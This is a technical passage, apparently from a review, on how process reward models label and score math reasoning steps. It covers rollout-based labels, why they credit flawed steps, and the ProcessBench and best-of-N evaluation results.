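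The same data give some idea of how much a small answer space helps a flawed solution reach the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, while GPQA questions offer four options. The next table includes only errors that fed into an answer and shows how many of those answers were correct. The last two models in the table are not reasoning models.

| Model | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
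| QwQ-32B | 12 of 25 (48%) | 203 of 585 (35%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 of 23 (35%) | 156 of 399 (39%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 22 (9%) | 108 of 349 (31%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 of 55 (5%) | 102 of 267 (38%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 20 (0%) | 47 of 288 (16%) |

For three of the five models, errors led to a correct answer much more often on the multiple-choice test than on AIME. Lee and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that a model with few options can make a mistake and still choose the right one. However, the AIME counts are small, and QwQ-32B showed the opposite pattern.

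How the errors that answers do use split between correct and wrong answers also depends heavily on which model annotates the traces. For DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, two annotating models labeled nearly the same share of errors as unused. But the first labeled 3.7% of all errors as leading to correct answers and 7.0% as leading to wrong ones, while the second labeled 9.2% and 1.1%.

The other routes (invalid rules that give true values, errors that cancel, unproved claims that are true, and recalled answers) are known mainly from examples. ProcessBench and the other human counts include some of these cases but don't separate them.

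### Whether a repaired error is a flaw

Yang and colleagues object to the usual practice of training process reward models only on steps up to the first error. They argue that this suited short solutions, because a model that went wrong rarely recovered and most of its later steps were wrong too. In a long trace, valid and invalid steps alternate. A process reward model trained this way never learns what a successful correction looks like, but it will have to score many of them.

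Two proposed rules determine how to label the steps after an error. Under *error propagation*, a step is incorrect if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach. Under *error cessation*, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. The table applies different rules to the calculation of 17 × 6 + 5.

| Step | Lightman and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
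|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 6 = 112 | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Adding 5 gives 117 | Not used | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 17 × 6 = 102 after a check | Not used | Incorrect | Correct |
| The answer is 107 | Not used | Incorrect | Correct |

All three agree that the first step is invalid and disagree only about what follows.

To test how existing reward models handle corrected errors, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers. One set had no errors, and the other had errors that later steps corrected. They counted a reward model as accurate if it accepted the solution.

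| Process reward model | No errors | Repaired errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Yang and colleagues treat the lower scores as failures, which follows if a solution counts as correct once the model has repaired its mistakes. If every step must be valid, the repaired solution should be rejected. Lightman and colleagues apply this stricter standard by multiplying the step scores, since a later repair can't make up for one low score. Yang and colleagues instead use the last step's score when they choose among solutions.

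Labelling the steps after the first error improved results modestly. Yang and colleagues trained one reward model on all the steps and another on the same solutions cut off at the first error. When each model chose among 64 samples, the one trained on all the steps was right on 79.2% of 500 MATH problems and the other on 78.0%. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, they scored 23.3% and 20.0%, a difference of one problem. The cut-off version also reached 79.2% on MATH when it was trained on additional solutions to make up for the missing labels.

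It makes most sense to judge the step and the solution separately. A step that makes a false statement is invalid even if the model corrects it later. But the final argument can still be sound if nothing in it depends on that step.

The process error rate depends heavily on which errors are counted. Of the 154 physics traces with correct answers, 24 (about 16%) contained an error of some kind. Leaving out the eight repaired or exploratory cases lowers the rate to about 10%, and counting only the two in which the argument for the answer failed lowers it to about 1%.

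The validity of some steps depends on what comes later. Squaring both sides of √*x* = *x* − 2 leads to *x* = 1 or *x* = 4, but only 4 solves the original equation. Mazdarani and Toxtli accept a step like this only if the solution later includes a check of every candidate. If the question asks for the largest solution, a model that skips this check still answers 4, and grading only the final answer can't detect the omission.

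### Planting errors to measure recovery

Natural traces can be misleading about how often models recover from errors. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that early errors typically carry through to the end, but its error analysis covers 601 traces with wrong final answers, which excludes the cases where the model recovered.

Researchers can avoid this selection by planting an error and letting the model continue. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* For each of 100 competition problems, GPT-4o mini wrote a first step with a single error, either in calculation, such as a flipped sign or a dropped term, or in reasoning, such as a misapplied rule or an unjustified inference. The researchers then told Qwen3-4B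 to continue the solution and correct any errors it noticed.

One planted step gives the interior angle of a regular *n*-sided polygon as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees, with the fraction upside down. For the seven-sided polygon in the problem, this comes to 252°. A model that checks the result could notice the mistake, because the angle must be less than 180°.

The researchers also trained versions of the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only a correct final answer. They trained some of these versions on solutions that began with a planted error.

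| Training | Ordinary problems (%) | Problems with a planted error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| No planted errors | 41 | 19 |
| Calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| Reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| Both kinds of error | 41 | 24 |

Ordinary training raised accuracy by ten points on normal problems but didn't help the model recover from a bad start. Training on planted errors may help a little, but the best version solved only five more of the 100 planted-error problems than the version with ordinary training, and each score has a standard error of about four points. The table groups results by the kind of error in training, not in the test, so it can't show whether calculation errors are easier to recover from than reasoning errors.

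Amjith and colleagues count any correct final answer as a recovery, so a recovery could mean that the model named and corrected the mistake, ignored the planted step or reached the answer by luck. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) uses a more careful design. The researchers planted numerical errors and checked by hand that each would change the final answer if the model carried it through. They then read the responses and separated recoveries in which the text identified the error from those in which the model returned to the right answer without mentioning it.

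A new continuation from an invalid step may also reach the right answer even when the original solution failed. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined traces from a small reasoning model on competition problems. Errors often appeared early and spread through steps that made sense locally, but the model could sometimes still reach the right answer from the same intermediate state.

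## How Monte Carlo rollouts label steps and credit flawed ones

Rollout labels credit some invalid steps because a model can sometimes reach the right answer after making one. How many invalid steps get credit depends on how often the model recovers, how many continuations it writes, and how researchers turn the results into a label.

### From rollouts to a label

*Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. This definition was inspired by Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by exploring how play could continue from it. The definition doesn't require the step to be true or to follow from the steps before it.

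Labelling a solution works like this:

1. Split the solution into steps.
2. Give the completer the problem and the solution up to the end of step *t*.
3. Sample *K* continuations, each of which runs to a final answer.
4. Compare these answers with the reference answer and count the matches, *M*.
5. Compute the label for step *t*, then move to the next step.

The two usual labels are

soft label = *M*/*K*,

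hard label = 1 if *M* ≥ 1, and 0 if *M* = 0.

Suppose a solution to 17 × 6 + 5 begins with "17 × 6 = 112", and the completer continues from there eight times. In six continuations, it adds 5 and answers 117. In the other two, it rechecks the multiplication and gets the correct answer, 107. The soft label is 2/8 = 0.25, but the hard label is 1, which marks the false step as correct in the training data.

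A step's label describes the whole prefix (everything up to and including the step), because every rollout starts from all of it. A valid step therefore also gets a 0 if it follows an error the completer can't repair.

*Math-Shepherd* built its training set by sampling 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, removing duplicates and having a third model, LLemma-7B, complete the solution eight times from every step. This produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. The reward model was trained on the hard labels because a yes-or-no label fits ordinary language model training without changes to the model.

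An argument for the hard label comes from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which states that, false positives aside, a prefix should count as correct if any rollout from it succeeds. On this view, one success shows that the right answer can still be reached, and the failures show only that the completer makes mistakes. The argument depends on false positives being rare.

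### How often a flawed step passes

Let *q* be the chance that a single rollout from a flawed step reaches the right answer. Like pass@N, the hard label needs only one success, so if the rollouts are independent, it marks the flawed step as correct with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴷ.

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
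| 0.05 | 19% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |

If the completer recovers from a flawed step one time in ten, the step has a 57% chance of passing with eight rollouts. If it recovers one time in twenty, the chance is 34% with eight rollouts and 96% with 64. More rollouts therefore make a false-positive label more likely, even though more sampling usually improves an estimate.

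The same formula applies to valid steps. If a problem is hard enough that the completer succeeds only 20% of the time from a valid step, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and the step gets a false-negative label. Using 64 rollouts would almost eliminate this error, but it would also label nearly every flawed step with *q* = 0.05 as correct. No choice of *K* can separate a valid step from a flawed one if both have the same chance of success.

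Luo and colleagues link the two kinds of error to question difficulty. On a very hard question, the completer may find no right answer even from a correct partial solution, while on a very easy one it may reach the right answer despite a wrong step. They therefore sampled 32 answers to each of their 12,000 training questions and dropped the questions with no right answers or no wrong ones. This removes only the extremes, since a question that the model answers correctly 95% of the time, or only 5% of the time, still has an 81% chance of staying in.

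Realistic values of *q* are hard to find, but the planted-error experiment by Amjith and colleagues gives a rough idea. The untrained model in that experiment recovered on 20% of the problems. If its chance of recovery were 0.2 on every problem, eight rollouts would pass 83% of the planted steps. If it always recovered on a fifth of the problems and never on the others, the rollouts would pass only 20%. The true figure for that model lies between the two. The figure may be lower in ordinary labelling, since the prompt in that experiment asked for corrections.

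The recovery rate depends on both the step and the completer. If one model recovers from an error 2% of the time and a stronger one 50% of the time, the same flawed step will pass 15% of the time with eight rollouts from the first model and 99.6% of the time with eight from the second. A stronger completer should reject fewer valid steps on hard problems, but it may also recover from more of the invalid ones.

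Some flawed steps lead to the correct answer even if no later step corrects them. Once a solution has cancelled the sixes in 16/64, the next line is 1/4 and nearly every rollout succeeds. If each rollout succeeds with probability 0.99, all eight succeed 92% of the time, which makes the soft label 1.0. The same happens when errors cancel out or an unproved guess is true.

### What more rollouts measure

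Soft labels avoid the rule that one success is enough. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, work out how accurate they are. The number of successes among *K* independent rollouts follows a binomial distribution, so the success share is on average equal to the completer's true chance of success, *q*, with variance

*q*(1 − *q*)/*K*.

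They also prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same rollouts has a smaller variance. For *q* = 0.5, the typical error is about 0.18 with eight rollouts and 0.06 with 64.

More rollouts make the soft label a better estimate of *q*. That is the right target for the models that Sun and colleagues train, which predict how likely a partial solution is to end correctly. For that use, the label's only error is random variation, which more sampling reduces. When the label is used to judge whether the step is valid, it also has a second error, the difference between *q* and validity, which more sampling does not reduce.

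This matters most when a flawed step makes the answer easier to reach. In the earlier polynomial problem, the unproved guess leads quickly to the right answer, while a valid opening to a full proof may leave much more work. Suppose rollouts from the guess succeed 60% of the time and rollouts from the valid opening succeed 20% of the time. The guess then gets the higher soft label about 93% of the time with eight rollouts each, and almost every time with 64 each.

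### Searching for the first error

To save rollouts, Luo and colleagues' OmegaPRM method uses a binary search to look for only the first error. The search starts by sampling eight rollouts from the midpoint of a solution that contains an error. If any rollout succeeds, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If they all fail, it searches the first half. It repeats this until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step.

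For a solution of *n* steps, the number of rollouts grows with *K* log *n* instead of *K* × *n*, where *K* is the number of rollouts per test. For a 16-step solution, four tests totalling 32 rollouts can replace 16 tests totalling 128. Luo and colleagues also keep the rollouts and start new searches from them, giving priority to those that ended in a wrong answer even though the completer usually succeeded from the same starting point. With the same computing budget, they produced 200,000 labelled examples by labelling every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM, of which they used 1.5 million for training.

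Their search can cut the text anywhere, so a step may not be a whole paragraph or even a whole sentence. It stops cutting when a piece is shorter than about a sixteenth of an average solution. They argue that a reward model doesn't need cuts that follow the meaning of the text. But a piece may contain only part of an inference, which makes it harder to say what it means for that piece to be valid.

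The search assumes that the tests produce no false positives or false negatives. If an error is recoverable, this assumption fails in a particular direction. Take an eight-step solution with a wrong final answer whose first error is in step 3:

1. The search tests the prefix that ends at step 4, which already contains the error.
2. One of the eight rollouts notices the error and reaches the right answer.
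3. The search moves on to steps 5 to 8 and never returns to step 3.

The later tests can't undo this mistake. They can only choose which of the steps from 5 to 8 to call the first error.

To see how much this matters, suppose rollouts always succeed from steps 1 and 2 and recover with probability 0.1 from each of steps 3 to 7. The final step contains the wrong answer, so no rollout can recover from it. The table compares binary search with testing the steps in order until one fails, using eight rollouts per test.

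| Step identified as the first error | Binary search | Testing in order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the true first error) | 19% | 43% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 11% | 14% |
| 6 | 14% | 8% |
| 7 | 14% | 5% |
| 8 | 18% | 6% |

The binary search finds the true error less than half as often as testing the steps in order. It stops at step 3 only if every rollout fails from both step 3 and step 4, while testing in order requires failure only from step 3. In practice, recovery probably becomes less likely as more steps build on the error, so the search would end closer to the true error. The search can also end too early if the midpoint is valid but all eight rollouts from it fail, because it then moves to the earlier half.

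Locating the error at the wrong step affects several labels at once. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice of marking every step before the located error as correct and every step after it as incorrect. If the search lands on step 7 in the example above, steps 3 to 6 all get positive labels, including the original mistake and the steps built on it.

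The same paper gives evidence that recoverable errors are a problem in practice. In one example, the completer fixes an obvious error in step 6 and reaches the right answer. Sun and colleagues also ran rollouts from 1,000 steps in PRM800K. Some steps that people had marked incorrect still had at least one successful rollout, so the usual rule would have marked them correct.

They also examined 22,000 solutions with wrong answers and found that the first error tends to come earlier in harder problems, so their search starts nearer the beginning for those problems. Errors may really come earlier there, since a person facing a hard problem may well go wrong at the outset. But rollout labels would tend to produce the same pattern even if the true errors were spread evenly, because in hard problems all the rollouts from a valid early step often fail. When the error positions come from rollouts,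 it is difficult to tell the two explanations apart.

### Solutions that already end in the right answer

If a solution ends in the right answer, the text after any step is a successful continuation from that step. Each prefix of the solution therefore has one success before the completer writes anything. A hard label that counted this success would mark every step as correct, however bad the reasoning was.

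*Math-Shepherd* uses new rollouts for each step instead, but their results are still correlated with whether the original solution's final answer is correct. An invalid step that often leads to the right answer is also more likely to appear in a correct-answer solution. Suppose a model makes two kinds of invalid step equally often, and reaches the right answer after one kind 5% of the time and after the other 80% of the time. If the same model generates eight rollouts per step, and a step passes when at least one of them reaches the right answer, about 67% of these invalid steps will pass overall.

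Now consider only the solutions with correct answers. The second kind of step accounts for

0.80/(0.80 + 0.05) = 94%

of the flaws in them, and eight rollouts will pass 96% of all the flawed steps. Filtering by final answer has already removed most of the errors that rollouts are good at detecting. Process labels are supposed to add information about exactly these solutions.

Some pipelines don't run rollouts on solutions with correct answers. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) accept these solutions as positive examples if they come from questions that the model usually gets right, and use rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. They acknowledge that some accepted solutions may contain errors that checking each step could catch, but they consider eight rollouts per step too much computation.

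The share of flawed solutions among these positive examples is their process error rate. Ding and colleagues built their training set from MATH problems and accepted only solutions to questions that were easy for the model, so the rate is probably below the 12% to 19% that human checkers found for MATH. Accepting whole solutions to olympiad problems would be much riskier.

### How well the labels match human judgement

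*Math-Shepherd* compares its automatic labels with human labels on 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, the hard label agreed with the human label 86% of the time. Agreement was 85.0% with a 13-billion-parameter completer, compared with about 75% for the best methods that match each step against a reference solution.

This result is good but narrow. With 160 steps, the margin of error is about five points either way. The test covered only grade-school problems, although more than half of the solutions in the training set answer MATH problems. The test also used the 70-billion-parameter model with four rollouts per step, while the training labels came from a smaller completer with eight. How good 86% is depends on how many of the steps were valid. If 80% were, a method that marked every step as correct would score 80%.

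Hard labels agreed less with the human labels when the researchers used more than four rollouts, a decline they attribute to false positives. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew. Both results fit the formulas above. Extra rollouts give a flawed step more chances to pass under the hard rule. The soft label instead settles near *q*, which for grade-school problems is probably high for most valid steps and low for most invalid ones.

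Larger completers also gave better labels in this test, and a completer's labels became noticeably worse when the 160 test questions were left out of its training data. The researchers conclude that a completer should see the questions in advance. That would help it succeed from valid steps, but a completer that remembers the answer can also reach it from an invalid step without repairing the error. The better labels suggest that the benefit outweighed the harm on these problems.

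Ding and colleagues ran a broader test on the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench. They used four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen. Each completer wrote eight rollouts per step, and the researchers compared the first step with no successful rollout to the first error that the human experts had marked. Each completer also answered every question 16 times from scratch so that the researchers could measure how often it got the question right.

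Labels that placed the error too early were usually on questions that the completer rarely solved. It failed from valid steps because it couldn't do the rest of the problem. Labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on questions the completer usually solved for the stronger Qwen completer, but were spread more evenly for the Llama completer. Ding and colleagues explain the late labels by self-correction. A completer can repair the first error for a while, but it eventually fails as more errors accumulate, and the label then falls on a later step.

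On questions that the completers usually solved, they found that when rollouts detected an error but put it in the wrong place, the location was typically too late and often only slightly off. A label that is one step late is less harmful than one that misses the error entirely, but it still marks the original mistake as correct.

One of their results seems to conflict with the warning from Luo and colleagues about easy questions. Among the solutions in which every step passed, Ding and colleagues found a smaller share of flawed ones when the question was easy for the completer. Both can be true, because they concern different proportions:

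- On an easy set, perhaps 4 of 100 correct-answer solutions are flawed. Even if rollouts catch none of them, only about 4% of the solutions that pass are flawed.
- On a hard set, perhaps 52 of 100 are flawed. If rollouts catch half of these and wrongly reject a fifth of the 48 sound ones, about 26 flawed and 38 sound solutions pass, so about 40% of those that pass are flawed.

In this example, rollouts detect errors better on the hard set, but their positive labels are much less accurate there. So a low share of false positives on easy questions may reflect how few errors there were, rather than how well the rollouts detected them.

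*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable measurements. It compares hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 completers with human labels on a test subset of PRM800K. The table gives accuracy (the share of steps on which the two labels agree) and F1, which combines the share of steps of one kind that a method finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

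| Completer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math 1.5B, base | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| Math 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| Math 7B, base | 0.646 | 0.674 |
| Math 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.665 | 0.671 |
| General 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.610 | 0.521 |
| General 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.610 | 0.551 |
| General 32B, instruction-tuned | 0.631 | 0.549 |

Every completer gets about a third or more of the labels wrong. The two scores together imply that neither valid nor invalid steps made up more than about 60% of the test set, so always guessing the more common label would score between 50% and about 60%, not far below the rollouts.

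Larger models don't consistently do better. The 32-billion-parameter model does slightly better than the smaller general models, but worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in mathematics. Training in mathematics seems to matter more than size, although the table has no general model at 1.5 billion parameters and no mathematical one above 7 billion. Xie and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the definition. In their view, a step's correctness depends on the reasoning before it, so the label shouldn't change when a different model continues the solution.

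Unsurprisingly, agreement is much lower here than the 86% in *Math-Shepherd*. PRM800K uses harder problems, and its creators deliberately chose solutions with convincing mistakes. The steps in this test are also more evenly split between valid and invalid than one would expect from ordinary grade-school solutions. The harder problems may also explain why larger completers helped in one study but not the other. If errors in grade-school problems are rarely recoverable, a larger completer mainly reduces false negatives. On harder problems, it may label valid steps more accurately but invalid ones less accurately. This is a guess, because neither study reports false positives and false negatives separately for each completer.

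Another warning sign is how few steps are labeled incorrect. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines VisualPRM400K, a training set for problems that combine text and images. The dataset contains 565,096 solutions with about 3.2 million steps, and each step has a score equal to the share of its 16 rollouts that succeeded. Under the usual hard rule, only 3.57% of the steps count as incorrect, and only 7.67% of the solutions contain both correct and incorrect steps.

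A step from which only one of 16 rollouts succeeds gets the same positive label as a step from which all 16 succeed. Li and colleagues use "pseudo-positives" for positive labels on steps with very low success rates. They suggest that the few successes are often incidental, such as when a later step corrects an error, and that in training these steps behave more like mislabeled incorrect steps. Solutions with many pseudo-positives were less useful for training than solutions with a similar number of negative labels but more reliable positive ones.

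A single success shows little about the completer's chance of success. One way to measure how little is to treat that chance as unknown and update the estimate after seeing the rollouts. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, then after one success in 16 rollouts there is an 88% probability that the true chance is below 0.2. After eight successes in 16, that probability is about 0.3%.

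This calculation shows that the completer would probably fail again, not that the step is invalid. A step with one success in 16 could contain an error that the completer rarely repairs, or it could be a valid step in a problem that the completer rarely solves. Requiring more than one success for a positive label made the trained reward models worse overall. Li and colleagues think this is because a stricter rule also marks valid steps in hard problems as incorrect.

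## What reward models learn from rollout labels

A reward model trained on many examples can average out random mistakes in its labels. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model whose predictions matched human step labels more often than they matched its own training labels. But the mistakes in rollout labels recur on the same kinds of step, so a reward model can learn to reproduce them.

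Zhang and colleagues measured how much of this carries over to the reward model. They trained separate versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from rollouts, a language model judge and people, then tested each version on ProcessBench and in best-of-8 selection.

### How ProcessBench scores a reward model

For each solution, the reward model has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues calculate two accuracies from the results. Let *a* be the share of erroneous solutions in which the model picks the step that the experts marked, and *b* the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean:

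F1 = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*).

This F1 differs from the one Xie and colleagues used for step labels, which doesn't take *b* into account. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so a model can't score well by accepting everything. One model in the next table accepted 95.0% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors. Its F1 on that set is 7.7, whereas the ordinary average of the two accuracies would be 49.5.

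The overall ProcessBench score is the average F1 across its four problem sets. Only 521 of the benchmark's 2,221 erroneous solutions have a correct final answer, so the score mostly reflects errors in solutions that a final-answer check would reject anyway.

### Rollouts, a judge and people

The table shows the overall F1 for each source of labels, along with the two accuracies on OlympiadBench.

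| Source of training labels | Training samples | Overall F1 | OlympiadBench errors located (%) | Error-free OlympiadBench solutions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 7.4 | 93.8 |
| Rollouts, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.7 | 41.3 |
| Judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 24.7 | 97.1 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7 | 87.3 |

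The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their labels. Using a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, instead of rollouts to label steps raised F1 by 6.4 points. Training on human labels gave a still higher F1 with less than a third as many samples. The human labels cover only MATH problems, yet the model trained on them was also the best at finding errors in olympiad problems.

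Rollout labels worked best on grade-school problems. On GSM8K, the model trained on the 860,000 rollout samples reached an F1 of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge. This is consistent with *Math-Shepherd*, which reported high agreement between rollout and human labels on GSM8K.

Of the two rollout-trained models, the one trained on Math-Shepherd data accepts almost every sound solution on OlympiadBench but misses most errors. The other flags an error in 59% of the sound solutions and still rarely finds the right step in the flawed ones. False-negative labels, which are more likely on hard problems, could explain the second model's results. But the two datasets also differ in their problems, solutions and completers, so these results don't establish the cause.

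Zhang and colleagues conclude from these two models that more rollout data still helps, but the models' training datasets differ in more than size. When they trained on 3 million of their own rollout samples, F1 was 40.2 with either hard or soft labels, almost the same as with 860,000 samples, as one would expect if the label errors aren't random.

### Finding errors behind correct answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested the four models on the 521 flawed correct-answer solutions alone. The next table compares their success at finding the errors with their best-of-8 accuracy averaged over seven test sets.

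| Source of training labels | Errors found in flawed correct-answer solutions (%) | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 3.8 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, Zhang and colleagues' data | 22.2 | 65.9 |
| Judge | 26.2 | 65.3 |
| People | 38.2 | 64.9 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the trends in best-of-8 accuracy and error detection as "completely opposite". That holds for the last three rows of the table, where accuracy falls as error detection improves, but not for the model trained on Math-Shepherd data, which scores lowest on both. With only three rows, the two orders would be exactly opposite one time in six by chance.

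The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small. The model trained on the 860,000 rollout samples beats the one trained on human labels by 1.0 point, and about two thirds of that comes from one test, Minerva Math, where they score 41.9% and 37.1%. On the other six tests, the average difference is about 0.4 points. All four models do worse than majority vote, which gets 66.2%.

The average detection rates give the four problem sets equal weight, although GSM8K contributes only seven of the 521 solutions. One GSM8K solution moves the average by 3.6 points, which is almost the whole gap between the models trained on judge labels and rollout labels for the same data. The gap between the models trained on human labels and on Math-Shepherd data is much more secure, with rates of about 33% and 4% when every solution counts equally.

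A model can reject many flawed solutions and still have a low detection rate, because a detection counts only if the model flags the right step. The model trained on the 860,000 rollout samples rejects most sound OlympiadBench solutions, so it probably also rejects many flawed ones, but by flagging the wrong step. The model trained on Math-Shepherd data more clearly accepts flawed solutions, and it has the lowest best-of-8 accuracy.

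Models that detect more errors can also be better at selecting answers. Zhang and colleagues released two models trained on solutions where rollouts and a judge agreed about the errors. The models found 53.9% and 58.1% of the errors behind correct answers, and their best-of-8 accuracies were 67.6% and 69.3%, respectively.

### Why best-of-N can favour a tolerant model

In best-of-N, a strict reward model gains nothing by turning down a flawed correct-answer solution, and it can lose when there is no sound one to choose instead. Suppose eight solutions to a problem include three flawed ones with the right answer and five with wrong answers:

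- A perfect step checker rejects all eight. If it then chooses at random, it picks a right answer 37.5% of the time.
- A more tolerant model accepts the three with the right answer and rejects the others. It always picks a right answer.

If one of the eight solutions is sound, both models always pick a correct answer. Tolerating flawed steps helps only when the model still rejects wrong answers, because a model that accepts every solution does no better than chance.

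This shows why best-of-N can overstate how well a model checks reasoning, but the size of the effect depends on how often no sound solution is available. More direct evidence comes from models that select answers about equally well but differ greatly at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues tested one of them, the outcome reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, on ProcessBench by scoring each partial solution separately.

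*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents RSP, a model that estimates at each step the chance that valid reasoning goes wrong and the chance that an earlier error gets repaired. These estimates link the steps, so a label for the final answer can also train the model's predictions for earlier steps. The full version uses both step labels and final-answer labels.

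| Model | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (outcome reward model) | 38.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 78.3 | 69.3 |
| RSP, final-answer labels only | 56.2 | 74.2 |
| RSP, both kinds of label | 65.8 | 74.4 |

The best-of-N figures for the Qwen and RSP models come from different tests, so they are comparable only within each pair. In both pairs, a large improvement on ProcessBench brings less than half a point in best-of-N, so best-of-N results alone would barely show the difference.

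RSP also shows that final-answer labels contain some information about steps. With step labels alone, it scored 58.3 on ProcessBench, only 2.1 points more than with final-answer labels alone. However, a language model judge had already filtered the dataset that Gan and colleagues used for final-answer labels, and this filtering removed some cases where the answer and the reasoning disagreed.

RSP's score of 65.8 is from September 2026, but it comes from a model with only four billion parameters and is far from the highest on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 when Zhang and colleagues used it as a judge. The scores near 40 for rollout-trained models are therefore far below what a model can reach on the benchmark.

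### What the last score measures

In the best-of-8 tests above, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores, so one low score can sink a solution. To see which step had the lowest score, they examined eleven reward models. For four of them, it was the last step in more than 40% of the responses:

- Skywork-PRM-7B: 42.2%
- Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B: 44.5%
- EurusPRM-Stage2: 52.9%
- EurusPRM-Stage1: 54.6%

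The last step usually contains the final answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that some process reward models have started to behave like outcome reward models. They blame this on optimising for best-of-N.

The figures don't show that rollout labels cause models to score the last step lowest. Three other rollout-trained models did so in only 9% to 17% of responses, compared with 26.8% for the model trained on human labels. One of the three, at 9.8%, used the same Math-Shepherd data as the model at 44.5%, so the base model or training method must matter too. A low score on the last step can also be correct, since that step may state a wrong answer.

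There is a more direct reason why the last score of a rollout-trained model resembles an outcome score. After the last step, there is nothing left to complete, so the rollout label is simply the result of the final-answer check. At earlier steps, the score predicts the completer's chance of success from there. Multiplying these predictions counts the same uncertainty several times, as in this example of two solutions to the same problem:

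| Solution | Step scores | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by a difficult method | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Wrong, after an easy start | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The product of the step scores and the lowest step score both rank the wrong solution higher, because the correct one begins with steps from which success was unlikely. Using the last score gives the correct ranking. If the scores instead measured whether each step was valid, the last score might not reflect an earlier error, so the product or the lowest score would be the better choice.

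Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 results mostly follow this pattern:

| Source of training labels | Lowest score (%) | Product (%) | Last score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 860,000 samples | 64.1 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Rollouts, 3 million samples | 64.0 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 64.9 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Judge | 65.6 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| People | 65.6 | 64.9 | 64.7 |

With the last score, two of the rollout-trained models overtake majority voting. For models trained on the judge and human labels, the lowest score works best, but by less than a point.

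The pattern is weaker for rollout-trained models from other groups. For RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, switching from the product of the step scores to the last step's score lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 63.1%. When a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, the same change lowered RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B's accuracy from 69.4% to 66.6%. So the last score isn't a safe default for every model trained on rollouts. Zhang and colleagues add that relying on the last score departs from the original purpose of a process reward model.

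### Why the most lenient label worked best

The usual hard label needs only one success. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more on their 3 million samples, up to all eight rollouts. ProcessBench F1 stayed at 40.2 when the requirement rose from one success to two, then fell with each further increase, to 29.5. Best-of-8 accuracy also drifted down, from 65.5% to 64.4%.

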